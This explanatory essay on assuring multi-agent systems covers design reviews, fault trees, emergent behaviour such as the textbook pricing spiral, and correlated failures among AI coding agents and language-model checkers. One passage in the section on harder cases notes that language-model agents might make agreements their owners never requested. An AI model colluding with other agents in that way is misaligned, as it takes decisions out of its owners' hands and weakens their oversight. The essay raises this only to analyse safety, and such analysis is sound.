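# Assuring multi-agent systems: the limits of design review and the role of whole-system analysis

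## Assurance by design review: the evidence and the reasoning

In engineering, assurance means grounds for justified confidence that a system has a stated property, such as being safe enough to operate. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024) starts from this definition, which follows the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026. In design-review assurance, confidence comes from documents: diagrams of how failures could combine, tables of how each part could break, and the minutes of meetings at which experienced people went through both. Engineers in spaceflight, aviation and defence have drawn much of their confidence from such documents for decades. Whole-system analysis, which can replace or complement design review, examines how the assembled system, or a model of all its interacting parts, behaves over time. The choice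 between them matters most when the parts make their own decisions.

An agent is a part of a system that observes, decides and acts for itself. It can be software, a robot or a person. A multi-agent system's behaviour depends on several agents acting on each other or on surroundings they share. Traffic at a junction is an example, because what each driver does depends on what the others do, and checking the drivers' licences can't show whether the junction will jam. The participants in such systems used to be human users. Faulkner and Nicholson (2023), in *Challenges in Safety Mitigation and Assurance of Multi-agent Complex Systems*, expect software agents to take over many of these roles. They ask how anyone could show that one such agent is adequately safe, and how having several agents affects the answer.

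A hazard is a state of the system that, with unfavourable conditions, leads to harm. A car following ten metres behind another at motorway speed is in a hazardous state, even if neither car has a fault and the trip ends safely. A crash would also require an unfavourable condition, such as the driver in front braking hard. Thomas (2013) defines the word in much this way in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, adds in its notes on the same method that a hazard belongs to the system and is not the failure of a single element.

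An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system has a stated property. For example, someone lending an old car to a nervous friend might claim that it will get the friend to the coast safely. The evidence is that a garage tested the brakes last month and the tyres are new, and the assumption is that the roads are not icy. The friend can challenge any part of this argument. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. McGeorge and Glomsrud recount that interest in safety cases rose sharply after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, when the public inquiry called for safety cases that operators would update at regular intervals and after any major change.

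### What a review board receives and decides

A board reviewing the design of a car's brakes might receive a package of six documents. The requirements state what the brakes must do, such as stop the car from a given speed within a given distance. The architecture shows how the pedal, two hydraulic circuits and four wheel brakes connect. The hazard log lists dangerous states, such as a moving car that cannot slow down, along with what the designers have done about each and who has accepted the remaining risk. A failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) lists how each part can fail and what would follow, such as a leaking hose disabling one circuit. A fault tree works in the opposite direction, starting from an unwanted event, here the loss of all braking, and using AND and OR gates to show which combinations of more basic events would cause it. Test reports give the stopping distances that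 engineers measured on prototypes.

*NPR 7123.1D*, NASA's rules for systems engineering, requires a project to pass through a series of reviews, from mission concept to disposal. At the critical design review, the board judges whether the design is mature enough for full-scale fabrication, assembly and testing to begin. The board receives the detailed design, the specifications to which manufacturers will build, and interface control documents, which fix what passes between parts. It also receives reliability analyses, a system safety analysis, an updated risk assessment, and a list of every single point failure with its effects and the reason for accepting it. The project must already have held the planned critical design reviews of its subsystems.

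NASA suggests twenty success criteria for this review, including that the detailed design "is expected to meet the requirements with adequate margins" and that the remaining safety risk will be at an acceptable level. Reviewers file discrepancies and requests for action. The review can close with some of these, or some differences of opinion between the project and the board, unresolved as long as there is a timely plan for dealing with them. A named official then signs a memo approving the next phase of work at a stated level of risk, without certifying that the system is free of hazards. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* practice also makes accepting risk an explicit step, after a programme has documented its hazards, reduced the risks and verified the reductions.

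### Where the practice came from and why it worked

FMEA is the oldest of these tools. Barsalou's *75 Years of FMEAs* (2024) dates it to 1949 but warns that published accounts disagree about the year and the organisation responsible. Fault trees came out of the Minuteman missile programme. Boeing credits Bell Telephone Laboratories with the idea in 1962 and itself with applying it to the missile; Ericson's (1999) history of the technique credits H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Labs and dates it to 1961. The analyses soon became standard reading for reviewers. SAE International's *Design Analysis Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1967) advised that an updated analysis should be a major consideration in design reviews, inspections and certifications.

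Design reviews grew out of expensive failures. Stephen Johnson's *The Secret of Apollo*, as quoted in NASA's notice of the book (NASA, 2013), describes how engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory found that they could solve many technical problems only by organisational means. They began inspecting parts and tightened test procedures because their missiles were unreliable. After problems arose where subsystems met, they also maintained interface drawings and held meetings to track and judge every design change. General Samuel Phillips then brought similar Air Force methods to the Apollo programme. Johnson concludes that spending more to ensure success cost these organisations less than failing. Review practices spread unevenly, however, and differed between NASA centres. Holmes and Pruitt (1983) examined more than 70 documents from eight centres and headquarters to draw up minimum guidelines,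 and settled on six reviews as the least a project should hold.

These methods suited the machines of their time, and even their critics say so. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, a manual for a newer kind of hazard analysis called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), set out four conditions under which engineers can take a system apart, study the pieces and add up the results:

- each component operates independently of the others;
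- a component acts the same on its own as it does in the whole;
- there are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions;
- analysts can examine interactions two at a time and combine the answers.

Leveson and Thomas grant that these assumptions held, or nearly held, for older electromechanical systems. Valves, relays and hoses mostly wear out independently, so a spare is worth having. If each of two brake circuits fails on one trip in a thousand, and for unrelated reasons, both will fail on the same trip about once in a million trips. That estimate is badly wrong if the circuits share a fluid reservoir and the reservoir leaks. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and they knew to look for it.

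### The two inferences

A board that approves a system on the strength of a design review makes two inferences that no single document contains. It infers that the whole system is safe because each part meets its specification, and that the design is sound because competent reviewers would have seen any problem and reported none.

Few engineers would defend either step in so bald a form. NASA, for example, also requires projects to manage interfaces and to confirm that the finished product does its job in its intended environment. McGeorge and Glomsrud give a more careful version of the first step. They borrow from computer science the assume-guarantee contract, a pair K = (A, G) in which the component delivers the guarantee G as long as the assumptions A about its surroundings hold. A brake supplier might guarantee a certain stopping force provided the fluid stays below a certain temperature.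 Someone must then show that each component meets its contract, and that each assumption follows either from another component's guarantee or from an assumption about the world outside the system. If so, the guarantee for the whole follows logically, and separate teams can assure their components without knowing how the others work inside.

This is a real proof, but it covers only what the contracts mention. McGeorge and Glomsrud use a separate method for assurance that the contracts are complete. That method is meant to account for component interaction and emergent behaviour (behaviour of the whole that arises from interactions and belongs to no single part). The first inference therefore depends on the list of assumptions and on the people responsible for noticing any that are missing.

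That person is usually a reviewer, which brings in the second inference. A clean review is evidence of a sound design only to the extent that the board would have caught a flaw. Suppose the chance that a design has a serious flaw is p, that reviewers find such a flaw with probability d, and that they never raise a false alarm. After a clean review the chance of a flaw is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If the probability of a flaw before review, p, is 20%, a clean review by people who catch nine flaws in ten lowers it to about 2.4%. A clean review by people who catch three in ten lowers it only to about 15%, though the minutes of the two meetings could look identical. These numbers are invented, but the assurance a clean review gives does depend on d, the share of flaws reviewers catch, and reviewers do miss some. The Aerospace Corporation (2015) studied defects that had escaped design reviews and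 cited a lack of people with the right domain expertise on the review team as a factor in 60% of them.

### The argument against relying on review alone

The case for going beyond design review has four premises.

1. Harm can arise without any part failing.
2. Interactions multiply faster than reviewers can check them.
3. Documents describe the intended system, not the one that runs.
4. Analysis of the whole can reveal dangers that, for the first three reasons, a review misses.

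The first premise is an objection to the step from parts to whole. Leveson and Thomas collect cases where this step fails, of which the loss of the Mars Polar Lander is the best known. The lander's software was meant to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the landing legs registered the ground. The legs normally produced false signals as they unfolded, but nobody had included this in the software requirements. The software treated these signals as a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres up. In a more everyday case, on the coast of Washington state, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the ferry's movement caused the devices to disable them, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

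The premise uses "failing" to mean that a part departs from its specification. In that sense the sensors, the software and the anti-theft devices all worked, so an FMEA that covers only how each part might break would have no entry for what they did. One could still say that the requirements failed in both cases, and Leveson and Thomas would partly agree, since they blame flaws in the engineering process that produced the designs.

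Arithmetic supports the second premise, up to a point. A system of n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 pairs for ten parts, 4,950 for a hundred and 499,500 for a thousand. Checking pairs may not be enough, because some interactions involve three parts. One driver may brake because a second swerved to avoid a third, for example, and a hundred parts form 161,700 groups of three. The number of possible situations grows faster still, while the number of reviewers grows, at best, with the budget. Ten agents that can each be in one of five states have nearly ten million joint states.

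But these are upper limits, since most parts of a car, for example, never affect most others. Interface drawings and contracts exist largely to keep it that way. The more freely a system's parts can influence one another, the closer it comes to the limit. A hundred software agents that can all message each other, or all write to one database, are near it, while the same number of components behind well-maintained interfaces may be far below it.

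The third premise depends partly on timing. A critical design review takes place before full-scale fabrication, so its documents can only describe the intended system. The system later changes, and the documents may not be updated to match. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, advises engineers to revise the assurance case whenever the design, the use, the context or their knowledge changes, and to treat it as an ongoing part of managing the system. This advice addresses a known temptation to file the case and neglect it.

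The lander is another example. Leveson and Thomas suggest that the requirements may have left out the false signals because the software was not supposed to be running when the legs unfolded. The software engineers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor. Estimated failure rates can also differ from what happens in operation. A manufacturer of lithium-ion aircraft batteries had determined that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. An environmental control system should have cleared the smoke, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered it.

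Agents that adapt would widen the gap further, because their behaviour can change after approval without anyone editing a drawing.

The argument also requires the fourth premise, that some other method can find the dangers design reviews miss. If none can, nobody has good grounds for confidence, and changing methods would be wasted effort. Leveson and Thomas give a small example of what a wider view can find. Pilots at an Austrian university kept breaking the rudder pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals held up in the real aircraft. Someone looking only at the components would buy stronger pedals or retrain the pilots. Studying how the pilots and the simulator interacted would reveal that the software left out the slight nose dip a real aircraft makes as it stops. Without that cue, the pilots didn't know they had stopped and kept pressing harder and longer.

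Leveson and Thomas also make the much larger claim that, in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the causal scenarios that the traditional methods found and many more, at lower cost. They advocate the method, and a record with no exceptions is a reason to check how the comparisons were run. The third premise also raises a difficulty. Control diagrams, simulations and formal models are descriptions too, drawn up by people who may leave out the ferry, so the premise applies to them as much as to the papers in front of a review board. Only a test of the assembled system avoids this problem, and only for the conditions that the testers thought to try.

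## What emergent behaviour is, and how to tell it from other surprises

A surprise in an engineered system may come from a broken part, a wrong requirement, or parts that work as intended but combine into something nobody planned. Only the last of these is emergent behaviour, which is behaviour of the whole that arises from interactions between parts and is not a property of any part alone. Ten lorries that are each under a bridge's weight limit can together exceed it, but that isn't emergent, because their weights add up whether or not the lorries affect one another. A traffic jam on the same bridge is emergent, because a single driver can't form one and it exists only because drivers react to each other.

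Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues define emergence in much the same way in *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*. They study systems assembled from independent machines that sense and act on the physical world. They call a phenomenon of the whole emergent if and only if it is of a new kind compared with what the parts do or have in isolation. It is of a new kind if explaining it takes concepts that don't apply to the isolated parts. The overloaded bridge fails this test too, since a single lorry already has weight, and they call such a phenomenon resultant.

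### Two booksellers and a $23 million textbook

Eisen recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that in 2011 a researcher in his biology laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, and the two new copies started at $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the page and worked out that a program was setting at least one of the new prices, and probably both. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a seller called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

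Each rule made some commercial sense. Eisen thinks profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. He suspects bordeebook had no copy, relied on its better customer ratings to attract buyers, and needed a margin so that it could buy the book elsewhere if someone ordered it.

Each rule is also harmless against a fixed price. If bordeebook stays at $100, profnath charges $99.83, and if profnath stays at $100, bordeebook charges $127.06. In both cases the price then stops changing. Each rule is also harmless against any list of rival prices that a tester draws up in advance, because profnath never exceeds the highest price on the list and bordeebook never exceeds it by more than about 27%.

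Let the two rules respond to each other, however, and every round multiplies the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684. If bordeebook starts at a price of p₀, its price after n rounds is

pₙ = p₀ × 1.2684ⁿ.

Starting from $100, the prices develop as follows.

| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | $100.00 |
| 1 | $99.83 | $126.84 |
| 2 | $126.63 | $160.89 |
| 3 | $160.62 | $204.08 |
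| 10 | about $849 | about $1,078 |
| 52 | about $18.4 million | about $23.4 million |

At one round a day, a $100 book would pass $23 million in under two months. The actual price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed, falling to $134.97, presumably because someone had noticed the price.

The product of the two factors alone determines whether the prices spiral. Prices climb without limit if it is above 1, stay constant if it is exactly 1, and fall if it is below 1. If profnath had undercut its rival by 22%, the product would have been about 0.991, and a $100 book would have fallen to about $63 after 52 rounds. This would have prevented the upward spiral, but the price would have kept falling towards zero, so the sellers would have wanted a minimum. A maximum on either seller's price would also have stopped the climb.

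Neither program failed, so a fault tree made up of component failures would have no entry for the loop. Assume-guarantee contracts could have exposed it if anyone had thought to write one about the highest price. Suppose each seller promises to stay under some ceiling as long as the other stays under its own. To keep these promises, bordeebook's ceiling must be at least 1.2706 times profnath's, and profnath's must be at least 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Profnath's ceiling would then have to be at least 1.268 times itself, which is impossible for a positive number.

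The example also suggests a practical test for emergence, which is to replace everything one part responds to with something that doesn't respond back, and to repeat this for each part. If the behaviour persists, it belongs to the part being tested. If it disappears for every part in turn, it comes from the interactions. Using recordings as the replacement can mislead, though. Replaying bordeebook's actual prices from April 2011 would lead profnath to charge millions, but only because the recording already contains the result of the loop.

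### Derivable, or underivable in principle

Anyone who has both pricing rules can derive the spiral in a line of algebra. Other emergent behaviour takes more work to derive. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) calls a large-scale state weakly emergent if it follows from the parts' rules and the outside conditions but can be derived only by simulation, which means applying the rules step by step and watching what happens.

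Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. He asks whether a certain pattern of five living cells will grow forever, and knows no way to find out except by running the rules. Every step follows from the one before, so the behaviour is not mysterious.

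Philosophers also discuss a much stronger kind of emergence. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when nobody could deduce the truths about it from truths about the lower level, even in principle. He believes that consciousness is the only clear case and that there is good reason to think there are no others.

Blom, Everdij and Bouarfa (2016) apply these categories to air transport in *Emergent Behaviour*. They class the risk of collision on parallel ocean routes as resultant, because analysts can calculate it without simulation from the route layout, the traffic and statistics on how far aircraft stray. They argue that most accident risk is weakly emergent, since people cannot follow all the combinations of early, late and unusual events in their heads. Their example of strong emergence is the safety culture of an airline or a control centre,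 because even simulation has not revealed its causal relationships. However, the fact that nobody has derived safety culture so far does not show that it cannot be derived.

The meaning of "strong" emergence varies between fields, so a reader has to check how an author uses it. SEBoK's *Emergence*, an entry in a reference guide for systems engineers, uses it for behaviour that designers did not anticipate, and gives the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada as a possible example. Chalmers would not call that strong emergence, because an unanticipated event can still be deducible from what the parts do.

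Safety engineers need the derivable kind of emergence, defined more broadly than Bedau defines it. Read strictly, his definition excludes the booksellers, because a formula gives the price in round 52 without anyone working through the first 51. But a hazard is just as dangerous when a formula can predict it. For assurance, the definition should cover any behaviour that the analyst can derive only by putting the parts together and working through their interactions, whether by algebra, simulation or exhaustive search. If a hazard were strongly emergent, and so underivable even in principle, people could learn of it only by running the assembled system and waiting. There is no good evidence that such cases exist outside consciousness.

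### Global goals and local instructions

Designers usually start from a goal for the whole system and have to turn it into instructions for each agent. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, locate the origin of emergent behaviour in this step. They write F* for the global specification, a test that the behaviour of the whole either passes or fails. A designer can rarely work backwards from F* to the right action for each agent, because the effects of joint actions are too complicated, and the agents often see only what is near them. So the designer writes a local specification for each of the N agents and relies on the combination

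F̂ = F̂₁ ∧ F̂₂ ∧ … ∧ F̂ₙ,

where n = N and ∧ means "and". This combination usually only approximates F*. Emergence, in their account, consists of the cases where the system satisfies F̂ but violates F*.

A second approximation is that an agent may meet its local specification only most of the time, especially if it learned its behaviour. Altmann and colleagues regard this as a familiar problem in all software development and machine learning. Splitting one goal among several agents is specific to multi-agent systems.

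The booksellers fit this account, except that nobody had the job of writing F*, because the sellers were separate businesses. Each program met its local specification every day. An analyst has to supply the violated goal afterwards, and it would be something like "the book is on sale at a price that someone might pay".

Altmann and colleagues also give a simpler formula. If π is the joint behaviour of the agents and π₁ to πₙ are their individual behaviours, a property F is emergent when

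F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ … ∧ F(πₙ).

The inequality covers good outcomes as well as bad ones, since the whole may pass a test that its parts fail. But it requires F to make sense for a single part, and often F doesn't. Rushby's *On Emergent Misbehavior* repeats Black and Koopman's example that "collision" means nothing for a car's brakes or steering taken separately. The account in terms of F* and F̂ avoids this problem because each local specification can have its own vocabulary.

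*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a theoretical example of the harmful direction, in which two message-passing agents are each safe on every input but unsafe as a pair. It concludes that "safety is not compositional", so in that model no general rule can guarantee that a system of safe agents is itself safe. A constructed example can't show how often such pairs would occur in practice.

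To demonstrate their mechanism, Altmann and colleagues built two small grid worlds in which agents move one square at a time. An agent loses one point for every step and gains 50 for reaching a target. Some agents planned their routes and others learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). The researchers prepared each agent without regard to the other and then ran them together, as a factory might combine robots from different vendors.

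In the first world, two agents had to collect a set of coins. One of them started equally far from two coins and could choose the one its partner was closer to. If it did, the partner reached that coin first, and then each coin after it, while the other agent trailed behind and collected nothing. In one run the partner took 20 steps to collect all the coins. The second world had two rooms joined by a door, with each agent's target in the other agent's room. Either agent could have walked straight through the door alone, but both started at the same distance from it, arrived together and blocked each other until the run ended at the researchers' limit of 30 steps.

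The researchers repaired both faults without giving the agents a shared plan. For the coins, they changed how the planners weighted steps, and made the learners treat a target as farther away if another agent was in the way. Over 20 random layouts, 15 of which had produced the unwanted behaviour, these changes saved at least four steps on average. At the door, they made the agents' routes differ in length, for example by sending one learner on a two-step detour. The learners then needed 13 steps on average and the planners 16.8.

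This clearly illustrates how a reasonable split of a goal can go wrong, but the researchers designed the worlds to produce such failures. They chose each repair after seeing the failure, which is the easier half of the problem. In the door world, training succeeded in only six of ten attempts. The coin repair can also fail if the agents' paths cross only just before the coin.

### Expected or unexpected, beneficial or detrimental

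Much emergent behaviour is intended. Kopetz and colleagues point out that people connect independent systems to get something no single system provides. They classify emergent behaviour by whether the designers expected it and whether it helps or harms the system's purpose.

| | Beneficial | Detrimental |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | The normal result of design, such as a group of clocks that keeps good time even if one fails | A known danger that design rules can prevent, such as deadlock today |
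| **Unexpected** | A pleasant surprise | The dangerous case, such as deadlock when it first appeared |

Deadlock is a permanent halt in which programs wait for one another. Kopetz and colleagues explain it with a seat reservation system in which type A processes lock the payment record and then the seat record, while type B processes lock them in the opposite order. A system that runs only one type never deadlocks. If both types run together, sooner or later an A will hold the payment record while a B holds the seat record, and each will wait forever for the other. The first people to see this could not explain it. A full explanation came around 1970, and computing students now learn how to prevent deadlock.

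Kopetz and colleagues add that deadlock is unpredictable even in theory, because nobody can foresee which of two processes will get a record if both request it at exactly the same instant. This matters less for safety than it may seem, because an engineer who can derive that a deadlock is possible can prevent it without knowing when it would occur, by making every process lock the records in the same order.

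On this view, a good designer tries to move behaviour from the unexpected and detrimental box to the expected and detrimental one, where someone can do something about it. Kopetz and colleagues concede that even a thorough analysis of the design will miss some detrimental behaviour. They recommend an independent monitor that watches the state of the running system and reacts when it departs from what the designers intended. Such a monitor can be simple because it doesn't need a model of the processes that produce the state. In the example above, a program that flagged any textbook priced above $1,000 would have caught the booksellers in round 10 without any information about either pricing rule.

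### Harder cases

**A component fault that spreads.** A burst hose that disables one brake circuit is an ordinary component failure. The alarm network that Kopetz and colleagues describe is harder to classify. A serious fault in an industrial plant sets off a shower of alarms, and the messages slow the network down. Senders that receive no acknowledgement in time resend their messages, which slows the network further until it collapses. Although the original fault lies in one part, the collapse is emergent because every sender is following its protocol and would do no harm on a quiet network. If the faulty part were repaired, the network could still collapse in the next alarm shower.

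**A plain specification error.** Altmann and colleagues set aside cases where F* itself is wrong, because people often fail to write down what they want from any kind of system. Their account still includes some errors that have little to do with interaction. Suppose the global specification for a warehouse includes a speed limit, and someone forgets to copy it into the instructions for one robot. The robot satisfies its local specification but violates the global one, so the case would count as emergent. But the robot would also speed in an empty warehouse, so under the definition used here this is a plain specification error.

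Some cases are both. The Mars Polar Lander's requirements left out the false signals from its legs, and the premature shutdown arose from the way legs, sensors and software interacted. Rushby describes a general pattern of this sort. Engineers verify that components A and B together deliver one property, and that A and C together deliver another, but overlook that C can disturb the interaction between A and B. The first property then fails when all three run together, although each component behaves correctly.

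**Deliberate collusion.** Eisen reports no agreement between the booksellers. If they had agreed to raise the price, the rise would still have required both of them, but each would have intended it, and an investigator could have discovered the plan by examining one seller alone. If two pricing programs separately learned to keep prices high without anyone asking them to, that would be emergence. The prices might look identical in both cases, so an investigator would have to tell them apart by examining the instructions, the objectives and any messages between the parties. The two are harder to distinguish when agents can make agreements that their owners never requested, as language-model agents might.

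Emergent behaviour need not be surprising. Congestion, for example, is both expected and detrimental. Blom and colleagues note that a fairly small increase in road traffic can make speeds drop suddenly, which reduces the number of cars that get through. Air traffic largely avoids this effect because there is a cap on the flow of aircraft. The cap is an example of what engineers can do about emergent behaviour once they have analysed it.

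### Does "emergent" only mean "not analysed yet"?

Rushby suspects that "emergence" in engineering is "more glitter than substance". He argues that traffic jams look emergent until the model of the individual car includes the rule that, in heavy traffic, a faster car cannot overtake a slower one and has to brake. The jam then follows from the model. On this view, qualities are emergent until people learn to explain them, when they become resultant, and weak emergence only reflects the weakness of current theories. Chalmers leans the same way in early notes attached to his paper, where he calls emergence "a psychological property".

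But the rule that Rushby adds describes what a car does when another car is in front of it, so it doesn't apply to a car on an empty road. His explanation of the jam therefore works through the interactions, as the definition requires, and the jam is still something that no car has alone. Kopetz and colleagues chose their definition so that it would not depend on what an observer knows, and Fromm, in *Ten Questions about Emergence*, likewise thinks that a definition probably needs neither an observer nor surprise. Deadlock is emergent even though it has had a complete explanation for half a century. The stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in under five minutes, is also emergent. According to Kopetz and colleagues, it still had no conclusive explanation six years later, partly because nobody had a detailed record of the order of events.

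The objection has more force against Bedau's narrower definition. Bedau insists that it is a fact about the system that its behaviour can be derived "only by simulation", and that even an ideal calculator would have to go through the steps. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports that Wilson (2013) and others take the notion to be about knowledge, and attempts to answer them. In practice it is hard to show that no shortcut exists, so a system may well get the label because nobody has found one. The broader definition doesn't depend on how that dispute ends.

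Distinguishing emergent behaviour from unexpected behaviour also helps engineers decide where to look. More testing of individual parts will find a defect in one of them, but no amount of testing the two pricing programs against fixed lists would have revealed the spiral.

Rushby rightly attributes harmful emergent behaviour in deployed systems to ignorance of the requirements that will matter, of everything the components can do, and of how they interact. Calling an accident emergent therefore doesn't excuse anyone. In the booksellers' case, the missing analysis was multiplying two numbers, though neither seller is likely to have had both. Eisen had them because he had kept reloading the page.

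## Fault trees: what they calculate and what they leave out

A fault tree shows the possible causes of an unwanted event, and an analyst who knows how likely the basic events are can also use it to calculate the probability of the unwanted event. The arithmetic is simple, but with several software agents the result can be wrong by a factor of a hundred even if every input probability is correct.

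### Building the tree

Suppose a company uses software agents to pay its suppliers. One agent drafts each payment. Two checking agents compare the account number with the company's records, and a release program sends the money if both approve. An analyst who wants to know how often a wrong draft gets through would take four steps.

1. Choose the unwanted event, which engineers call the top event. Here it is that money goes to the wrong account because the draft contained the wrong number.
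2. Ask what could let this happen. Either both checkers approve the draft, or the release program sends the money without waiting for them. Either is enough, so an OR gate joins the two.
3. Break down each cause in the same way until only basic events remain, whose likelihood the analyst can estimate. Both checkers approve only if checker A misses the error and checker B misses it too, so an AND gate joins these two events.
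4. List the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event.

If A and B stand for the two misses and R for a premature release, the top event T is

T = (A AND B) OR R.

The minimal cut sets are {A, B} and {R}. The combination {A, R} would also cause the top event, but it isn't minimal because R alone is enough. Since {R} has only one member, the release program is a single point of failure and would belong on the list of such points that NASA requires at a critical design review.

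Large trees have too many cut sets for anyone to find by eye. Bozzano (2017), in *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems*, describes tools that find them by searching a formal model of the system for the smallest sets of faults that can lead to the top event. He adds that the faults in a cut set may lead to the top event only under certain conditions in the system's environment. For instance, two missed errors do no harm if the receiving bank rejects payments whose name and number don't match.

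### From cut sets to a probability

Suppose each checker fails once in 1,000 tasks, where a task is a draft with a wrong account number, and the release program jumps the gun once in 10 million. If the basic events are independent, the analyst multiplies the probabilities within each cut set and adds up the results:

P(T) ≈ P(A) × P(B) + P(R) = 0.000001 + 0.0000001 = 0.0000011.

So about one wrong draft in 910,000 gets through. The sum overstates the risk because it double-counts cases in which both cut sets occur, but the difference is negligible at these probabilities.

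The calculation also helps the company decide what to improve. Halving the failure rate of one checker would cut the total risk by 45%, while making the release program ten times more reliable would cut it by only 8%. Such comparisons are a good reason to draw fault trees, provided the multiplication is right.

### When failures share a cause

Multiplying P(A) by P(B) assumes that checker B is no more likely to miss an error when checker A has missed it. But if both checkers have instructions to ignore leading zeros, both will approve an account number whose only error is a missing or extra leading zero.

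A common way to allow for this is the beta-factor model. If p is the failure probability of each checker and β is the share of its failures that come from a cause affecting both, then

P(A AND B) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.001 and β = 10%, this gives 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about one in 10,000. That is a hundred times worse than the one in a million expected if the checkers failed independently, although each checker is as reliable as before. The table shows how often all the checkers miss the same error, assuming a shared cause always affects them all.

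| Share of failures with a common cause | Two checkers | Three checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

If the checkers fail independently, adding a third makes it a thousand times less likely that they all miss the same error. The company's total risk falls only by a factor of about eleven, because the release program can still pay too early. If 10% of failures share a cause, adding a third checker makes almost no difference.

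Fault trees can express common causes. The analyst adds a basic event C for the shared cause, and {C} becomes a minimal cut set of its own. But someone has to suspect that the cause exists and find a value for β, the fraction of a component's failures that come from shared causes.

### Programs that people wrote separately

Redundancy came to software from hardware, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that its benefits don't carry over automatically. A second copy of a program has the same mistakes as the first, so engineers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a voter takes the majority output.

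*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before all 27 were run on the same million random inputs.

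Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. In the most striking case, a version from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a version from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would probably have had no failures in common.

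About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They didn't blame the specification, which others had already used and corrected.

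Two checkers with no defect in common still won't fail independently if some wrong drafts are harder to spot than others. Suppose 1% of wrong drafts are hard to spot, and each checker misses a tenth of the hard ones and none of the easy ones. Each checker then fails once in 1,000 tasks, as before. But both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of tasks, or one in 10,000, the same as with a 10% common cause.

Knight and Leveson used a single problem, and the longest program had 1,004 lines. They claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independent failures predicts, not that it never works, and they advised against using it in crucial systems until there was more evidence. Some advocates of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

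*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entry test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many agents had made the same geometrical mistake, drawing the circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them.

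Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues had every possible trio of programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program in a trio made, but not those that at least two shared.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Using checkers from different AI developers may not eliminate common causes of failure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came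 from different developers.

This 60% is how often two models agree when both have failed, whereas the β in the payment example is how often one fails when the other does. The 60% matters when one model checks another's answers, because a checker that would have made the same mistake marks the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer.

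In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) combined both questions in a single score for pairs drawn from 38 models, some of them newer, on ten sets of test questions. A score of 0 means that two models give the same wrong answers as often as expected from their error rates and the wrong answers other models tend to give. The maximum is 1. They also estimated how differently the models produce text by measuring how much better two models' outputs compress together than separately. The most similar pairs averaged 0.167, and the least similar averaged 0.086. Choosing dissimilar models seems to help, but even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would explain.

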